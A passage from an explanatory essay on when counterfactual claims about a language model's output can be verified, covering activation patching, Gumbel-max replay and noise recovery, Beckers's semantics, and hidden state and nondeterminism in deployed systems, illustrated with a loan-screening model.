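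In a structural causal model, by contrast, a unit is one setting of the exogenous variables. The date matters only if some function in the model uses it, directly or indirectly. If none does, and the exogenous variables have the same values in both runs, the two runs belong to the same unit. Under Imbens and Rubin's definition, they involve two units with identical potential outcomes. The prediction for the applicant is the same under either definition, and the auditor still needs a reason to think that nothing relevant has changed.

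The auditor needs the two assumptions behind Holland's scientific solution: temporal stability (the timing makes no difference) and causal transience (an earlier exposure has no lasting effect). A network with fixed weights that clears its activations after each run satisfies both, as long as the software doesn't pass in the date or anything from earlier runs. She also has better grounds for these assumptions than people have for the faucet, because she can read the code to see what the program uses and compare the weights file with the one the bank used on the day.

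So in practice the warning doesn't apply to a system without memory, although Imbens and Rubin's definition still does. The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees with their passage in the comments on his blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026). He accepts that generalising from a unit at one time to the same unit at another requires assumptions, but points out that generalising from one unit to a different one does too. For the loan model, a repeat run requires much weaker assumptions than inferring this applicant's result from other people's.

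Many systems built around a model have memory. Suppose the bank's software stores each application and flags a second one from the same person as possible fraud. It might then reject the applicant's full-time application because she had already submitted a part-time one, which violates causal transience. The auditor would need to restore the system to its state just before the original decision.

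The auditor observes the output of a second run and infers the counterfactual from it. If the premises of that inference hold, the counterfactual is identified, so she can be as certain of her answer as she is of the premises.

### The case against counterfactual claims in interpretability

Joshi and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They argue in a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML that counterfactual claims, about what a model would have output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention, remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They use refusals to illustrate the limits of the evidence at each level. A classifier that predicts refusals from a layer's activations doesn't show that the layer computes the refusals. An edit that changes the refusal rate doesn't show that researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the edit will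 work against new ways of tricking the model. Finding activations that would have made the model refuse a particular prompt supports a claim about only that run.

They also compare what researchers hope to learn from three common methods with what the evidence supports. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers think carries out a task.

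| Method | What researchers want to claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts | The features reconstruct the activations well with few active at a time (associational) |
| Automatic descriptions of features | The feature stands for the concept in the description | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text (associational) |
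| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Disabling the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts (interventional) |

Joshi and colleagues class all three of the desired claims as counterfactual. They also audited 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026, comparing the level of each claim's method with the level of its wording. They classed "correlates with" as associational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording above the level of the method (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 41.1% of the scored claims and two levels for 12.4%.

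These figures are rather uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original annotation with human oversight. When seven language models reclassified the claims from fixed instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Their agreement about the level of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Hedging didn't lower a claim's level, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The overall rate falls to 47.0% if 12 claims whose gap depends only on conventional phrasing are counted as having no gap.

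Joshi and colleagues also classify the word "encodes" inconsistently. In their audit it marks a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational one. Somebody who trains a classifier and writes that the model "encodes" sentiment therefore has a gap of two levels under the audit and none under the checklist. The audit is reasonable evidence that the field uses causal words loosely, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentage. Joshi and colleagues say the audit isn't evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

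### Can both positions be right?

The thesis that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable, taken literally, conflicts with the argument for a second run. Joshi and colleagues say that patching carries out the action step but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction. In the Eiffel Tower example, they ask what in the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led to "Paris". For a deterministic network with a fully recorded input, there is nothing further to find. The program is the structural model, and running the remaining layers is the prediction step.

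Parts of their paper support this. The audit codebook lists patching on a particular prompt as a counterfactual method. They leave open when activation patching coincides with a counterfactual, and the four premises above are one set of conditions under which it does. They also ask whether there are tasks where interventional and counterfactual answers provably differ. The loan screener with the threshold sampler at temperature 1 is a simple example of such a task.

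Their thesis is more convincing for edits to concepts. Suppose adding a vector v to a model's activations makes its answers more honest on average. A researcher can add v during one run to see what the model would have said with v added. But to find out what it would have said "if it had been more honest", she needs to know which change in the activations corresponds to greater honesty, and v may be the wrong change. Joshi and colleagues point out that such a vector may mix several concepts. If the honest examples used to find v were also more formal, v might make the answer more formal, and no number of runs with v would separate the two effects.

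Controlled supervision, such as texts that vary in honesty but not in formality, is useful here. A named activation doesn't require it, because the program already determines which number the researcher is changing.

Joshi and colleagues also use "counterfactual" in more than one sense. In a differently worded abstract on the ICML website, they describe counterfactuals as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples. These predictions are harder to verify than a claim about one recorded run, and running that prompt again can't test them.

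### From one output to a mechanism

Showing that the output would have differed for one input does not establish that the same mechanism produces such outputs across many inputs. In the loan example, replacing A with its full-time value turned the denial into an approval. Suppose a second applicant has the same values of A and B, but a low income that adds 0.5 to D. Replacing A now reduces D from 1.35 to 0.45, and the model still denies the loan. Both results are correct, but the first does not show that A decides the outcome for part-time applicants in general.

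An average over many prompts can hide a patch's effects on individual outputs. If the patch turns ten denials into approvals and ten approvals into denials, the approval rate doesn't change.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes activation patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims". This is fair for one fully recorded run. But the book also cites patching as evidence that particular blocks in the middle layers often hold factual associations, and supporting that claim requires knowing how the effect varies across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching (which follows an effect along particular connections), new families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated activations. The controls matter because a disruptive edit might change the answer wherever the researcher makes it.

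Researchers can also test a proposed circuit by replacing the components outside it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which a circuit does well if this barely changes the model's predictions. Such a result is evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour on the tested inputs. Another circuit might also be sufficient, so researchers need to search for alternatives before calling this one "the" mechanism.

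The evidence can be quite strong when the task is narrow. *THEIA* (2026) describes a network trained on three-valued logic (true, false and unknown). The researchers constructed pairs of OR problems, one with the correct answer "true" and the other "unknown", and kept the pairs where the network got both right. They then copied one internal vector from the "unknown" run into the "true" run. The answer changed to "unknown" in all 4,719 pairs, across five random seeds. A single pair would show only that the vector affected that answer, but the full set supports a general claim about the vector's role in problems of this kind. Other kinds of problems would need their own tests.

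## What would a randomly sampled text have been under a different prompt?

At any temperature above 0, a rerun of the edited form is a new unit, so it can't show what the model would have output for this applicant. The denial rates of 0.7 and 0.4 narrow the possibilities but don't determine that output either.

### What the output probabilities leave open

Every draw belongs to one of four groups, depending on the answers it would produce for the two forms. Let a be the probability of a draw that leads to a denial with either word. The denial rates then determine the other three probabilities:

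| Answer to "part-time" | Answer to "full-time" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| deny | deny | a |
| deny | approve | 0.7 − a |
| approve | deny | 0.4 − a |
| approve | approve | a − 0.1 |

None of these probabilities can be negative, so a lies between 0.1 and 0.4. If the model denied the part-time form, only the first two rows remain possible, and the probability that it would have approved the full-time form is (0.7 − a)/0.7, which lies between 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 and 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86.

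Simple programs can produce the values at both ends of the range. The threshold rule, which always lists "deny" first, gives 0.43. The altered rule from earlier, which denies the full-time form whenever the draw R is 0.6 or more, gives 0.86, because every draw below 0.6 now leads to an approval. A program that lists the more probable answer first follows the altered rule, and this design is fairly natural because a program that discards improbable tokens has to rank them anyway. If the program made a separate, independent draw for each form, a would be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the answer would be 0.60.

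More generally, suppose the actual answer had probability p under the actual prompt and q under the other prompt. With two possible answers, the probability that the answer would have been different lies between

max(0, p − q)/p and min(p, 1 − q)/p

Beckers gives an example in which this range runs from 0 to 1. He states the condition that p is less than q, which allows the lower end to be 0. The noise he uses to reach 1 also requires p + q to be at most 1, because it assigns separate portions of the probability, p and q, to two kinds of draw. Both conditions hold for the applicant whom the model approved with "part-time" on her form, where p = 0.3 and q = 0.6. The rates therefore don't limit the probability that she would have been approved with "full-time". For the applicant who was denied, p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, so neither condition holds and the range is narrower.

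In *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026) call a joint distribution over the actual and counterfactual outcomes a "coupling". Infinitely many couplings fit the same two sets of probabilities, so anyone who wants a single number must choose a coupling.

### The Gumbel-max model

Chatzi and colleagues make the choice by specifying the sampler. At each position i in the text, it gives every token t in the vocabulary a noise value of its own, g, and picks the token with the largest sum:

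T_i = argmax_t [ log p_i(t) + g_i,t ]

The noise values are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution. A program can compute each one as −log(−log V), where V is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This procedure selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, so nobody could tell from the answers that the operator had switched to it. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed the Gumbel-max model for counterfactuals in 2019, in work on evaluating decision policies.

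For the loan screener, let D again be the score of "deny" minus the score of "approve", which is 0.85 for the part-time form and −0.41 for the full-time form. The model denies a form if D plus the difference between the two noise values is above 0. Since the model denied the part-time form, this difference was above −0.85, and the model would also have denied the full-time form only if the difference was above 0.41. The difference between two independent Gumbel values exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + e^x), which is 0.7 at −0.85 and 0.4 at 0.41. Given the denial, the probability that the model would have approved the full-time form is therefore (0.7 − 0.4)/0.7 ≈ 0.43, as with the threshold rule. Sinnott and colleagues prove that with two possible outcomes the Gumbel-max model always reduces to a threshold on one uniform number.

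### Replaying a run

In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a user asks a model for its favourite colour, and the model answers that its favourite is blue, the colour of the sea. The user wants to know how the answer would have continued if the model had picked "purple". Rerunning the model from "purple" with new random draws might lead it to thank the user for asking. If the original random draws are replayed instead, the model might add that purple is the colour of lavender.

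Their replay algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep the original tokens before the edit, and insert the new token.
2. At the next position, regenerate the noise values that the original run used there.
3. Run the network on the edited text so far to get new probabilities.
4. Add the noise to the log-probabilities, pick the token with the largest sum, and append it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model picks the end token or reaches the maximum length.

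If the edit is in the prompt, it comes before the whole answer, so the algorithm regenerates every token.

The program saves the state of the random number generator at each position and regenerates the noise from it. In the software library PyTorch, each state is 16 integers. Storing the noise would take much more space, because a 500-token answer uses 25 million noise values when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

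Chatzi and colleagues point out that saving the seed, the number that starts the generator, is not enough when the edit is inside the answer. The original run used its first random numbers for "My", the first word of the answer. If the auditor supplies the text up to "purple" and restarts from the seed, the program uses those numbers for the word after "purple" instead. When only the prompt changes and the model writes the whole answer again, the program uses the random numbers at the same positions as before, so restarting from the seed should work, provided that nothing else uses the same generator.

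### Counterfactual stability

The reason for choosing Gumbel noise over other kinds is a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler picked token t, and the edit changes the probabilities from p to p′. The sampler may switch to another token t′ only if

p′(t′)/p(t′) > p′(t)/p(t)

The replay can switch from t to t′ only if the edit raised the odds of t′ relative to t. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the sampler picks A. An edit changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, which improves A's odds, so the replay must pick A again. Before the edit, A had the larger sum of log p and noise. The edit raises log p for A and lowers it for B while both noise values stay the same, so A still has the larger sum.

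With only two outcomes, stability is the same as the monotonicity assumption from earlier. In the loan example, it means an approval can't turn into a denial when "full-time" replaces "part-time", which again gives 0.43. Stability also applies to larger vocabularies, but there it doesn't determine a single answer.

Using Gumbel noise also doesn't guarantee stability in every setup. If the system discards the least probable tokens before the draw, changing the prompt can eliminate the original token even though its odds have risen relative to a token that remains.

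### Recovering the noise from a finished text

Most existing texts come without any record of the generator. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore infer the noise from the text, a procedure they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. It is the abduction step for a Gumbel-max sampler. At each position, the procedure

- runs the original network on the preceding text to get the score of every token,
- draws a total (score plus noise) for the token that actually appears, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the scores,
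- draws a total for each other token from its own Gumbel distribution, cut off so that it stays below the winner's, and
- subtracts the scores to get the noise values.

The changed model then generates its text with this noise. If the new text is longer than the original, the procedure draws fresh noise for the extra positions.

The recovered values are a random sample from all the noise that could have produced the text, so each pass gives one possible counterfactual. Over many passes, about 43% would change the applicant's denial to an approval. If the bank had used a Gumbel-max sampler and saved its states, replaying them under the changed prompt would give the single counterfactual for her case.

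This procedure needs the original network's scores, and it assumes that the original sampler worked like a Gumbel-max sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the assumption by appealing to a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In that model, each option's total is a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, and the option with the highest total wins. They use a known theorem to show that, with more than two options, this model produces softmax probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel. But this doesn't establish that a given program samples this way, and one that uses a single uniform number per token doesn't. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they are relying on precedent and that other mechanisms are possible.

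### What happened when researchers replayed texts

Chatzi and colleagues tested replay on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one story, a Captain Lyra finds a legendary island but loses everything she loves. They changed her name to "Maeve" in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The fresh rerun diverged from the original within a few tokens. The replay matched it word for word until the captain first saw the island, but then gave her a happy ending with a lost lover. The seemingly irrelevant name had changed the token probabilities enough to change the ending.

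For a larger test, they generated answers to 2,000 questions from a collection of real conversations. They made two edited copies of each answer, one with a random token replaced in the first half and one with a random token replaced in the second half. They regenerated everything after the edit and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separated it from the original, relative to its length. Replays were closer to the original than fresh reruns for both models and across the sampling settings they tried. On Llama, they also tested a sampler that lists the vocabulary in a fixed order and uses one uniform random number per token. Its replays were also closer to the original than fresh reruns, but not as close as replays with Gumbel noise.

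The result confirms that shared noise makes texts more similar, and that how similar they are depends on the sampler. It can't show which sampler gives the correct counterfactuals, because each one gives the correct counterfactuals for a model that uses it.

They also had the models invent census records, then changed a person's sex or race and replayed the rest of the record. With Llama, changing a man to a woman usually lowered the income or left it the same, and changing a woman to a man usually raised it or left it the same. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were equal, so comparing them would not have revealed this.

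Ravfogel and colleagues used recovered noise to look for side effects of edits to a model. MEMIT changes some of a model's weights so that it gives a different answer about a particular fact. They used it on GPT2-XL to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome and, in a separate edit, the koala's home from Australia to New Zealand. They also tested steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction, and instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of following instructions. For each edit, the original model continued the openings of 500 random Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. The researchers then worked out what the edited model would have written instead.

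A perfectly targeted edit would leave nearly all of these sentences unchanged, since few have anything to do with museums or koalas. MEMIT came closest, but its sentences still differed from the originals by about 10% to 15%. Instruction tuning changed an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player. Resampling with new noise would have been much less informative, because the sentences would have changed even without an edit. With the recovered noise, the unedited model reproduces each sentence exactly, so every difference is due to the edit. The size of the difference still depends on the assumption of Gumbel noise.

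A second test used 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, only 54.6% of the counterfactual sentences gave Rome as the museum's location, and 45.4% still gave Paris. Other details changed along with the city. In one pair, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre, in 1308, to a Pope Hadrian, in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues note that small differences in token choice build up as the text gets longer, so a large difference between two texts can begin with a slight change in the probabilities.

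### Beckers's alternative

Beckers argues that this approach describes neither the software that ran nor a language model as people normally understand it. The software itself is deterministic, because its pseudo-random number generator computes numbers from a seed, which may come from the clock. The answer the model would have given to a different prompt could then depend on whether it ran on Tuesday or Wednesday. Beckers considers such details irrelevant to what users want to know.

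On his preferred, idealised reading, the next token is random, with the probabilities the network computes, and no further mechanism selects it. The Gumbel method falls between the two readings. Like the literal reading, it includes a sampling mechanism, but it replaces the software's own mechanism with another and treats the result as the same language model.

To make the idealised reading precise, Beckers uses what he calls a nondeterministic causal model. Like a causal Bayesian network, it gives each variable a probability distribution given its parents instead of a function. His rule for counterfactuals has two parts:

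- If all of a variable's parents keep their actual values, the variable keeps its actual value too.
- If any parent has a different value, the variable gets a new random value from its ordinary distribution, and its actual value makes no difference.

The simple semantics follows quickly. Each token depends on the entire text before it, so the prompt is a parent of every token in the answer. If the prompt changes, the second part of the rule applies to all of them. Multiplying their ordinary probabilities gives the usual distribution of answers to the new prompt:

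P(Y* = y* | X = x, Y = y, X* = x*) = P(Y = y* | X = x*)

Here x and y are the actual prompt and answer, and the asterisks mark the counterfactual ones. For the applicant, the rule gives 0.60, the approval rate for full-time forms. The first part of the rule preserves consistency.

The two parts of the rule can give very different results for nearly identical prompts. Suppose someone adds a space to the end of the part-time form without changing the denial rate of 0.7. Under the simple semantics, the model would certainly have denied the form without the space, but there is a 0.30 chance that it would have approved the form with it. Under the Gumbel-max model, it would have denied both. I find the second result more plausible for ordinary software, where the random number generator would have produced the same number with or without the space. If the draw were genuinely random, it is less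 clear that there would be any fact about what it would have been.

### Stability without shared noise

Beckers can also add stability to his account without assuming noise variables. He uses a selection function, which specifies the values a variable may take in the counterfactual, given its actual value and the actual and counterfactual values of its parents. He then conditions the variable's ordinary distribution on those allowed values. A function that allows every value gives the simple semantics. To add stability, he uses a function that allows only the values that counterfactual stability permits.

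In the loan example, this second option overstates the average probability of approval. After a denial, stability permits either answer to the full-time form, so the probability of approval remains 0.60. After an approval, stability rules out a denial, so the probability is 1. The average over the actual decisions is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, but the model approves only 0.60 of full-time forms. The simple semantics and a structural causal model both give the correct average of 0.60. The stable selection function may still be useful for generating similar texts, but its probabilities can't all correctly describe what the same model would have done.

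Beckers's main evidence against the Gumbel-max model is an example he takes from other researchers. It has three possible answers. The actual answer was 1, which the new prompt makes impossible.

| Answer | Probability, actual prompt | Probability, new prompt | Gumbel-max counterfactual | Simple semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 1 (actual) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

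Both columns of counterfactual probabilities satisfy stability, so stability can't explain why the Gumbel-max model favours answer 2. Beckers concludes that the model adds a bias unrelated to what we learned from the actual answer.

I don't think this is quite right. If the sampler adds Gumbel noise, we can learn something about answers 0 and 2 from the actual answer. Both had lower totals than answer 1, so very large noise values are less likely for either of them. The change in their probabilities then has more influence on which of them wins, and answer 2 gained more, since its probability doubled while answer 0's rose by a third. The exact probability for answer 2 is 1 − 0.4/1.15, or about 0.65. But if the software doesn't use Gumbel noise, we have no reason to think the answer carries this information, and Beckers's complaint is justified.

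### What the simple semantics assumes about hidden state

Beckers's proof requires that only the prompt, the earlier tokens and chance affect the next token, with the settings counted as part of the model. This condition might hold for the language model itself but not for the bank's system.

Suppose the bank's software picks strict or lenient instructions with equal probability and doesn't record which. Under the strict instructions, the model denies every part-time form and 70% of full-time forms. Under the lenient ones, it denies 40% of part-time forms and 10% of full-time forms. The overall denial rates are still 0.7 and 0.4, and a fresh rerun of the full-time form, with newly picked instructions, has a 0.60 chance of approval. But the denial of the applicant's part-time form makes it more likely that her instructions were strict. If we keep her instructions the same and redraw only the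 tokens, the full-time form's probability of approval is (0.5 × 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9)/0.7, or about 0.47.

Even someone who accepts the idealised reading can't always get the counterfactual by resubmitting the form. Beckers himself warns that the simple semantics doesn't carry over to the sequential decision problems Oberst and Sontag studied, where the next state depends only on the current one and the model often omits relevant variables.

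### Other ways to share the noise

Sinnott and colleagues argue that the right coupling depends on the kind of outcome. The Gumbel-max model treats all the options alike, which makes sense for unordered categories such as types of loan. For outcomes with a natural order, such as credit ratings from poor to excellent, they use a single noise value that moves the outcome up or down a scale with fixed or estimated cut-offs.

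The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the loan screener can also answer "refer", which sends the application to a human. With invented probabilities for this version, and an application that the model denied, the two couplings give:

| Answer | Probability for "part-time" | Probability for "full-time" | Full-time answer after a denial, ordered | Full-time answer after a denial, Gumbel-max |
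|---|---|---|---|---|
| deny | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| refer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| approve | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 |

With the ordered coupling, the best outcome this applicant could have received was a referral, whereas with Gumbel noise her most likely outcome would have been an approval. Both couplings fit the same output probabilities and satisfy counterfactual stability.

In simulations where the true counterfactuals were known, Sinnott and colleagues found that using the Gumbel coupling for ordered data roughly tripled the counterfactual error, even when the model fitted the observed data about as well. With more training data, the estimated probabilities approached the true ones but the counterfactual error levelled off, as we should expect if the probabilities don't determine the coupling.

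Another limitation is that these samplers attach noise to tokens and positions regardless of meaning. If the model must answer "A" to approve and "B" to deny, and an edit to the prompt swaps the labels, noise that favoured a denial will now favour an approval. Similarly, in longer texts, once the new text has an extra word, the noise values after it apply to different places in the sentence. Keeping the noise the same therefore may not preserve the meaning, which matters for an agent whose choice of action may span many tokens.

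*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses recovered noise to show students an improved version of their own writing, which should reach a target score while staying close to the original. The method multiplies the noise by a number β, and higher values are meant to keep the new text closer to the student's. On a collection of summaries by school students, it achieved a similarity of 0.39 and an agreement of 0.67 between the intended score and the score an automatic grader gave. Of the three alternatives, the one with the highest similarity reached 0.50, but its agreement was only 0.10.

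These texts are not counterfactuals about a model's output, because students wrote the originals and the recovered noise never existed. The method also recovers the noise with a shortcut that doesn't sample from the exact distribution. Multiplying the noise by β affects the choice of token in the same way as setting the temperature to β, so any value other than 1 changes the model as well as the prompt. These problems don't matter if the aim is to give a student a helpful example.

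### Choosing a method

Shared noise is useful for comparing averages. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate how much "part-time" raises the denial rate. She runs pairs of forms through the model and counts 1 if it denies only the part-time form, −1 if it denies only the full-time form, and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 0.3 with any coupling, so she doesn't need the coupling to be a true description of anything. The variance is 0.45 with independent draws but only 0.21 with shared Gumbel noise, so sharing the noise lets her get the same precision with less than half as many pairs. Beckers reports that Nina Corvelo Benz and colleagues used the same idea in 2025 to compare language models with fewer samples.

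Beckers thinks stability is a disadvantage when the aim is to find an explanation, because favouring answers close to the original makes it harder to find a small change to the prompt that produces a very different answer. He suggests a selection function that allows only answers that differ considerably from the actual one and are at least as probable under their own prompt. He hasn't tested it yet.

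A problem with the simple semantics is that it can credit an edit with changing the answer even when the edit leaves the model's probabilities the same. Adding a space at the end of the form comes with a 0.30 chance of approval, so an auditor would have to compare the 0.60 for "full-time" with 0.30 rather than 0. With shared noise, such an edit never changes the answer. The simple semantics is better suited to advising an applicant who plans to submit a new form.

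The best way to audit one logged run is to replay the software's own sampler from its saved state. Beckers considers this impractical because language models keep no record of their steps, but Chatzi and colleagues save the generator states, which are such a record. His point about Tuesday and Wednesday isn't a problem either, because the auditor is asking about one decision, and the seed used is part of that decision.

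She needs the sampling code as well as the saved state. If the logged draw was 0.65, the program that always lists "deny" first would have approved the full-time form, but the one that lists the more probable answer first would have denied it. Replaying the decision with Gumbel noise, the standard choice in the literature, could give the wrong answer for either program. An operator who wants stable counterfactuals can install a Gumbel-max sampler in advance, so that replays of later decisions use the mechanism that produced them.

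## What can be claimed when part of the model's state was not recorded?

Even a perfect record of the random draws may not be enough to replay the applicant's denial. The bank's software might have added instructions to her form, looked up documents, or sent the request to one of several models. An outside auditor usually sees only the form and the answer.

An agent uses a language model to choose actions as well as to write text, and *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes it as a loop. In each round, the software assembles an input from the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory, retrieved material and the available tools. The model writes an output, the software turns it into an action, and the action's result becomes part of the state for the next round. The output of a single model call is a fixed function of the weights, the assembled input, the decoding procedure,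 the random number generator's state and the numerical environment in which the program runs. All of these belong to the applicant's unit, and any of them may be missing from the record.

### What the auditor may not have

For a counterfactual about the word "part-time", the auditor needs to know whether the word affects the missing item. If it does, the auditor needs to recompute the item for the full-time form; otherwise the item keeps its actual value in the counterfactual, even if nobody knows that value.

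| Missing item | Fixed, random or affected by the form? | Treatment in the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Random | Keep the draws |
| System prompt (the operator's instructions) | Usually fixed; random if the operator is testing several | Keep it |
| Model version | Fixed between updates; random if a router splits the traffic; affected by the form if the router reads it | Keep it, or run the router again |
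| Retrieved documents | Affected by the form, through the search | Keep the document collection and repeat the search |
| Memory | Fixed when the run starts, affected by the form afterwards | Restore the starting contents |
| Tool results | Affected by the form if the tool receives the word; may also change with time | Restore the tool's data and repeat the call |
| Withheld reasoning | Affected by the form and by the sampling noise | Generate it again with the same draws |
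| Activations | Affected by the form | Recompute them |

Missing activations are the least serious gap, because anyone with the weights and the full input can compute them again.

Retrieved documents are harder to deal with. Suppose the software searches the bank's lending rules for passages that match the form, and "part-time" brings up a page on irregular income. If the auditor changes the word but leaves that page in the input, she learns what the model would have answered if only its copy of the form had been different. The applicant wants to know what would have happened if she had written "full-time", and the search might then have found other pages. To answer her, the auditor needs the search program and the document collection as it was that day.

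Logs of tool results have a similar limitation. A log may show that the software queried a service for the typical income of part-time clerks, but it won't contain the figure for full-time clerks, because the software never requested it. Hydari and Iqbal list snapshots, recorded outputs and simulated tools as ways to replay such steps. Recorded outputs are enough only while the replay makes the same calls as the original run.

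### Identical runs at temperature 0

Rounding can make otherwise identical runs differ, even at temperature 0. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If the program rounds after each step, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds down to 256 each time. Adding the two ones first gives 258. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that using 32-bit numbers for parts of the calculation can reduce the differences between runs but isn't guaranteed to eliminate them.

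The order of additions can change because a service processes many users' requests together in batches, and the program splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The applicant's answer might therefore depend on how busy the service was. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that batch size is the main reason for the variation at temperature 0. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions another cause, fast routines in which the order of operations varies from run to run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) warns that temperature 0, a fixed seed and a batch of one don't guarantee identical outputs.

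In a structural causal model, the batch is another exogenous variable. An outside auditor can't reconstruct it, but she can check whether it is likely to affect the decision on a given form. Suppose she submits the part-time form 1,000 times and the model denies it every time. If conditions were similar on the day of the decision, she can be 95% confident that rounding changes the answer to this form in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. She also needs to repeat the test with the full-time form, which may be closer to the borderline.

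Rounding also shifts the token probabilities slightly, so it can disrupt a replay at higher temperatures. Suppose rounding changes the chosen token at one position in 1,000 (an invented figure), even when the replay reuses the original random draws. The probability of at least one change in a 500-token answer is then 1 − 0.999^500, or about 0.39, and everything after the first changed token may also differ.

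An operator can prevent much of this. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes custom routines that give bit-for-bit identical outputs at any batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes a system, LLM-42, that checks tokens after generating them and redoes them where necessary, so the overhead falls mainly on requests that need exact reproducibility. An outside auditor can't choose which routines the service uses.

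### Three versions and no record of which one ran

Suppose the bank runs everything at temperature 0 and has solved the rounding problem, but a router sends each request at random to one of three versions of the model. The router's choice does not depend on the form, and the router does not record it. The table shows two systems of this kind.

| Answer to "part-time" | Answer to "full-time" | Share of requests, first system | Share of requests, second system |
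|---|---|---|---|
| deny | deny | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| deny | approve | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| approve | deny | none | 0.3 |
| approve | approve | 0.3 | none |

Both systems deny 70% of part-time forms and 40% of full-time forms, so a fresh rerun of the full-time form has a 60% chance of approval in either system.

In the first system, the applicant's denial rules out the version that approves both forms. Of the remaining 0.7 probability, 0.3 belongs to the version that would have approved the full-time form, so the probability that she would have been approved with that form is 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. In the second system, it is 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86. These are the two ends of the range consistent with the denial rates when the unknown was a random draw.

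The simple semantics gives 0.60 in both systems. It fails for the service as a whole for the same reason it failed with the unrecorded instructions in the previous section, which is that a hidden state would have been the same with either word. Here the hidden state is the version the router chose. The version that handled the applicant's form would always give the same answer to the full-time form, so nothing is left to chance after the router's choice. Even Beckers's rule keeps the version fixed if we include it as a variable.

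The auditor may be able to tell the two systems apart, because a version handles many requests, whereas a random draw is used only once. If the service keeps each user on one version throughout a session, the auditor can submit both forms in each session and count how often each pair of answers occurs. The first system would deny only the part-time form in 30% of sessions, and the second would do so in 60%. This method assumes that the first form in a session doesn't affect the answer to the second, and that the mix of versions hasn't changed since the decision.

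### A posterior over hidden states

The step from 0.60 to 0.43 is abduction, with the version as the unknown. If h is the hidden state and e is all the evidence about the case, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ_h′ P(e | h′) P(h′)

The counterfactual averages over this posterior, whereas a fresh rerun uses P(h), the distribution before the decision.

Other evidence about the hidden state can improve the estimate. In the first system, suppose 90% of requests to the version that denies both forms take more than two seconds, compared with 30% of requests to the version that denies only part-time forms. If the applicant's request took more than two seconds, the weights of these versions become 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the probability that she would have been approved falls from 0.43 to 0.09/0.45 = 0.20.

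Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found the same mistake in systems that generate video of what a car's camera would see. In one example, a red car emerges from a side street while the camera car follows its recorded route. The researchers ask what the camera would have recorded if its car had accelerated instead. The usual method gives the model the new route and the video up to the change, but leaves out the rest of the recording. Nothing in that input indicates that the red car will appear, so the model generates a plausible video without it.

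They checked such predictions with a driving simulator, which can rerun the same world with a different route. They tested two models, and neither model's direct predictions matched the simulator's result. A simple method that transferred what the original camera saw into the new view brought the predictions considerably closer. The comparison covers only about a second after the change and assumes that other road users don't react to it.

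### Bounds from a finite number of response types

The auditor could calculate 0.43 or 0.86 because she knew how each version behaves and how often the router picks it. Without this knowledge, she has to consider every hidden state that fits the data, and these states might include dozens of versions or a large memory file.

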